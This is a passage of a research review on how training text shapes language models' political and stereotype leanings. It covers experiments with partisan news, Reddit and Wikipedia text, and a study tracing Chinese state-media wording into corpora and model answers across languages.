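The base model of Olmo 3 already leans the same way as the later versions, but its stances are weaker, and on two of the eight policies they aren't significantly different from zero. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the model's answers already match its training text after pretraining.

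In earlier work, Rozado found that conversational models lean left, and with three of his four methods, which scored longer text, he found a mild left lean in base models too. The fourth method used three political tests, each repeated ten times, and base models scored close to the centre on them. That result could suggest that the slant comes from post-training, but Rozado suggests that base models often answer test questions incoherently, which would hide any lean they have.

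Suppose a model would score −4 on an economic scale if it responded to the content of every question, but it does so only a quarter of the time and otherwise answers at random. Random answers average zero, so the model scores −1. If post-training taught it to respond to the content every time and changed nothing else, its score would move to −4, and it would appear to have become much more left-wing.

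This also explains why Ceron and colleagues could find a strong correlation in a model with weak stances. Incoherent answers shrink the size of the lean, which a political test with ten repetitions measures, but they largely preserve its pattern across policies, which the correlation measures. Dividing all eight of a model's scores by four leaves their correlation with the text unchanged, and averaging thousands of answers removes most of the random variation. Pythia, however, gave so many invalid answers that the pattern became uncertain too.

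So the two sets of results are compatible, and the direction of the slant probably appears before post-training. It is still unclear how much post-training adds. A change in scores after post-training could mean that the model has moved further left or only that it has become better at answering questions, and Olmo 3 is the only one of the three families with public data for every stage. Researchers have to choose the training text themselves and see what changes to separate the two explanations.

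## Does changing the training text change the answers?

Ideally, researchers would train two models on text that differed in only one respect and ask both the same political questions. If the answers differed by more than they would between two models trained on the same text, the text would be the cause. But training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers usually continue pretraining a finished model on a small amount of extra text. These experiments have moved models' political answers in the expected direction, but they are a poor guide to how much the same text matters when it is scattered through trillions of tokens.

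### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They assembled six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets, and the same three from Reddit. The centrist Reddit collection came from forums that aren't about politics. They removed anything a classifier flagged as hateful, to test the effect of ordinary partisan text. Then they continued pretraining two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection.

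Both models took the Political Compass test before and after the additional training. GPT-2 wrote a reply to each of the 62 propositions, and a classifier judged whether the reply agreed. RoBERTa only fills in missing words, so its prompt contained a gap ("I ___ with this statement"), and its answer counted as agreement if words like "agree" were more probable there than words like "disagree".

The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift that Feng and colleagues highlight came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's score on the social scale from 2.97 (mildly authoritarian) to −3.03 (mildly libertarian). Most shifts were much smaller. On the test's 20-point scales, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points on social questions and 0.61 on economic ones, while news text moved it by 0.64 on social questions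 and 0.90 on economic ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that Reddit users argue more about social issues, while newspapers report more on the economy.

Some of this movement could come from the model becoming more or less likely to agree with any statement, which can shift a Political Compass score by itself. But that would not easily explain why left-leaning and right-leaning text moved the scores in opposite directions.

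Training RoBERTa on more partisan text, or for more passes over the same text, left its economic score near the centre and moved its social score, but not close to either end of the scale. Feng and colleagues also split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text.

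The extra text also affected models that Feng and colleagues later trained to detect hate speech. All the detectors learned from the same labelled examples, so only the earlier partisan text differed. On hate speech against Black people, the two versions trained on left-leaning text scored 89.8 and 89.9 out of 100, while the two trained on right-leaning text scored 88.0 and 88.8. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning versions scored slightly higher (86.4 and 86.9, against 85.1 and 86.2). The gaps are small, but they suggest that giving two annotating models identical instructions and examples won't remove a difference from pretraining.

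### How much Chinese state media is in the text?

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces the influence of state media from training text to models' answers in six studies. The researchers chose China partly because its government sends newspapers scripted articles to print, and repeated wording is easy to trace. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to such scripts, and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets "state-coordinated media".

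Their first study searched for this wording in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they measured the overlap in five-word sequences. If every sequence occurs only once, the measure is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and $s$ is the number they share. A web page with 900 sequences and a news article with 400 that share 120 would score 120 / 600, or 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

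About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or bodies, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The 1.64% is a share of documents, not words, and most of the matching pages reproduced only passages. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so the wording spreads well beyond its original publishers. This may help explain why Li and colleagues found that state media's own sites supply only 0.2% of Chinese pages in another corpus.

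Waight and colleagues also found that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to one, but that ratio compares copies of one source with originals of the other. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to one.

### Do commercial models know the phrases?

Nobody outside the companies can search the training text of GPT or Claude, so the second study tested which phrases the models could reproduce. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 that were typical of the other text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and counted it as memorised if the continuation was nearly identical to the original.

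The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and did no better on the ordinary ones. The state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, even though official language is formulaic. In CulturaX, only 6% of their openings had a single observed ending, compared with 44% for the ordinary phrases. The models therefore probably saw the state phrases in training rather than guessed their endings, although the test can't show how often or on which sites.

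Waight and colleagues have since repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Part of the rise may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring also now counts a match anywhere in the reply, and a longer reply has more places for one to occur.

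### Adding state-scripted news to Llama 2

In the third study, the experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese text. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the first by broad topic, year and length. The third was a random sample of CulturaX, matched by length, from which they had removed anything resembling state-coordinated media.

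Each version then received the same short fine-tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. The table paraphrases what the models replied, in Chinese, when asked whether China is an autocracy.

| Extra text (64,000 examples) | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, and power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |
| Unscripted news from the state-controlled press | No, its system is a hybrid |
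| Other Chinese web text | Yes, it is led by the Communist Party |

GPT-4o scored each model by comparing its answers to 144 questions about China with those of the version trained without the extra text, and picking the answer more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, each version's answer would be picked about half the time. After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's answer was picked almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. GPT-4o may be biased for or against Xi Jinping, but it compared two answers to the same question, so any bias should affect both.

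All three sets of text made the answers more favourable, including the ordinary web pages. Training on more Chinese text therefore has some effect by itself, and comparing only with the original model would have made the whole change look like an effect of propaganda. Scripted news had the largest effect. Its lead over unscripted news is the more striking result, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered broadly similar subjects. That comparison probably understates the effect of state media as a whole, since the unscripted articles are state media too.

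The win rate measures how often an answer was warmer, not how much warmer it was, so a model that added one kind word to every answer could win 100% of the time. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge each answer on its own, and scripted news again produced the largest rise in favourable answers. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. Among the other languages, it was largest in Japanese, followed by Korean. Both share some written characters with Chinese, and therefore some tokens. Answers about other countries changed much less, whereas a general drift toward flattering governments would have affected those answers too.

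The main doubt is about scale and timing. Each training example had at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 examples come to at most 3.3 million tokens. That is less than a millionth of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, and so little text would be very unlikely to have the same effect if it were mixed in at random. In this experiment it came last, when new text can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a plausible mechanism, not a simulation of how companies train their models.

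### The same questions in Chinese and English

If state media influences commercial models mainly through Chinese text, those models should portray China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction, which Waight and colleagues had registered before running the human evaluation. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know the original language of each answer, chose the more favourable one. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% when it wasn't.

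With language models as judges, the pattern also appeared in three other models and was stronger in the larger ones.

| Model | Share of pairs about China in which the Chinese answer was more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Waight and colleagues checked these labels by applying Egami and colleagues' correction with a random sample of human judgements. The estimates barely changed.

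The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with 822 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot in Chinese and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable in every model. Waight and colleagues estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in their source were about Chinese politics, and nearly half of those in a hand-labelled sample asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, rather than information.

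The gap between languages is consistent with state media shaping the models, but it could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write about it in English, even when the state hasn't scripted what they write. Training Llama 2 on ordinary Chinese web text also made its answers more favorable to the government, so this difference in opinion probably explains part of the gap. Separating it from state influence is difficult in principle, because censorship also removes criticism from ordinary text.

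Newer models still show the gap. For *Model Audit*, Waight and colleagues asked nine models 828 questions about six countries and had a panel of six models judge the answers. The nine included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and all of them gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. The companies have since released even newer models, but a pattern that runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be limited to one generation.

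The gap between a model's Chinese and English answers does not measure its slant. In direct comparisons with the other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most pro-China in both languages. Yet its Chinese answer was judged more favourable to China than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. DeepSeek refused 22.5% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. The rerun leaves those questions out, so it may miss the most sensitive ones.

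### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Almost everyone who writes in Polish or Turkmen does so within one country's media system, whereas Spanish text comes from about twenty countries. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. They then compared the results with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

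In countries with less press freedom, the answer in the national language was more often the more favourable of the two. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so. Waight and colleagues suggest that competing news outlets give readers more negative news.

The relationship with press freedom was specific to questions about the home country. The researchers tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, because a model might simply be more polite in some languages than in others. The results were also much the same when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

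This is still a correlation across countries. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the index's two least free categories, and countries with a controlled press differ from Denmark or Norway in many other ways, including how much their citizens publish online. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship in the newer models. Refusals again complicate the results, because DeepSeek V4 Pro declined a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%.

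### From state media to party politics

Waight and colleagues name two main limits. They could identify only some of the text that the Chinese state influences, and almost none of its indirect effects, so the 1.64% is probably too low. Also, none of their experiments can show what a commercial model would have answered if it had never seen state media. They rely on the six studies together because the results of each one alone have other possible explanations.

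Findings about text that favours a government may not apply to left-leaning or right-leaning text. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training text and little used elsewhere. Chinese state media fits most of this description, but partisan text in English fits it badly because it comes from thousands of writers who phrase things differently, in the most plentiful language on the web. The same number of partisan documents might therefore have a weaker effect. Feng and colleagues' small average shifts are consistent with this, though their models are too different from Llama 2 for a direct comparison.

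### Wikipedia from three different years

Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, trained small models from scratch, which avoids the problem of the important text coming last in training. They used about 1.5 million sentences from each of three copies of English Wikipedia, dated 2018, 2020 and 2024. They had GPT-4o write sentences expressing stereotypes and added up to 1,000 of them, at most 0.07% of the text, to some of the training sets.

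The test measures stereotypes, which are beliefs about what a group of people is like, rather than ideology, which is a set of positions on how society should be run. It contains 1,508 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a group, such as women or disabled people, and the other contradicts or weakens it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 0.5 is neutral. Stereotypes and ideology can go together, but a model could score 0.5 and still support every left-wing policy on a questionnaire, or every right-wing one.

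| Stereotyped sentences, as a share of the text | Score, small models | Score, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | 0.513 |
| 0.02% | 0.483 | 0.500 |
| 0.07% | 0.524 | 0.491 |

In the small models, a few hundred sentences among 1.5 million raised the score. In the larger ones, built like GPT-2, the score fell slightly, but well within the variation between models, which had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Kabir and colleagues infer that greater capacity makes models more robust. That may be true at this scale, but their larger models have only 12 to 14 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 2 13B. Among much bigger models, Elbouanani and colleagues found that the larger ones were more biased about politicians' names.

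The score also varied with the year of the Wikipedia copy. With no stereotypes added, one type of small model averaged 0.34 on the 2018 text, 0.47 on the 2020 text and 0.45 on the 2024 text. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to changes in Wikipedia over time, and show that three separate samples from the 2020 copy give similar scores. But the average sentence was 22 words long in the 2018 text, 29 in the 2020 text and 15 in the 2024 text. Edits to Wikipedia surely did not halve the average sentence length in four years. The three copies were probably processed differently, which could have changed the scores even if the articles had stayed the same.

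The test can also give odd results for weak models. Some of Kabir and colleagues' simplest models, which predict each word from the previous five by counting, scored about 0.26, probably because their training text contained too few of the test's word sequences for them to score either sentence sensibly. A score that low would otherwise suggest a strong bias against stereotypes.

### Fine-tuning on political answers

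Fine-tuning can also change a model's politics. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which small amounts of ideologically slanted example answers shifted models' positions, even on topics the examples didn't cover. The two partisan models that Rozado tested are further evidence that extra training can deliberately produce a left-wing or right-wing chatbot, although the right-wing one moved only slightly past zero on his index.

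Later training can also weaken the influence of pretraining text. In their main experiment, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 to answer questions using 6,706 general-purpose examples, mostly in English. When they repeated the experiment with the same examples translated into Chinese, the extra news text made less difference to the Chinese answers. The examples had no political purpose, so a company might reduce the influence of its pretraining text without trying to. This makes it harder to predict a finished chatbot's answers from its corpus, even if the corpus shaped the base model.

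### Removing or rebalancing the text

All of these political experiments add slanted text. A developer who wanted a less slanted model would more likely remove slanted text, give it less weight, or rewrite it. It is hard to find a published experiment that makes any of these changes to Wikipedia or partisan text before pretraining and then measures the model's political answers. Waight and colleagues call training many large models from scratch on different mixtures prohibitively expensive.

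Removing 43% of the Dolma 3 documents that Ceron and colleagues' classifier labels left-leaning, or only about 1.7% of the whole corpus, would leave equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents. The labels contain errors, so the corpus would be balanced only according to the classifier. It would also cover some subjects less, because the two sides don't write about exactly the same things. Training a second model with the same number of neutral documents removed instead would show how much of any change in the answers came from having less text.

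Testing Wikipedia's effect would be harder. The researchers would have to remove Wikipedia itself, copies on other websites, and the synthetic questions and answers that developers make from its articles. The model would then know fewer facts, which could change its answers for reasons unrelated to slant. Rewriting the articles to remove loaded words while keeping the facts would avoid this problem, but it would test only the effect of tone. Replacing them with Grokipedia's articles on the same subjects would test the combined effect of tone and the choice of facts.

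Each version would also need several training runs, since two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Suppose repeated runs on the same text produced stance scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to +1. Comparing three models trained with Wikipedia to three trained without it would give a margin of error of about ±0.11, so the comparison could miss a modest effect. Smaller models would make more runs affordable, but if they answered political questions as incoherently as Pythia did, their answers would show little stance to measure.
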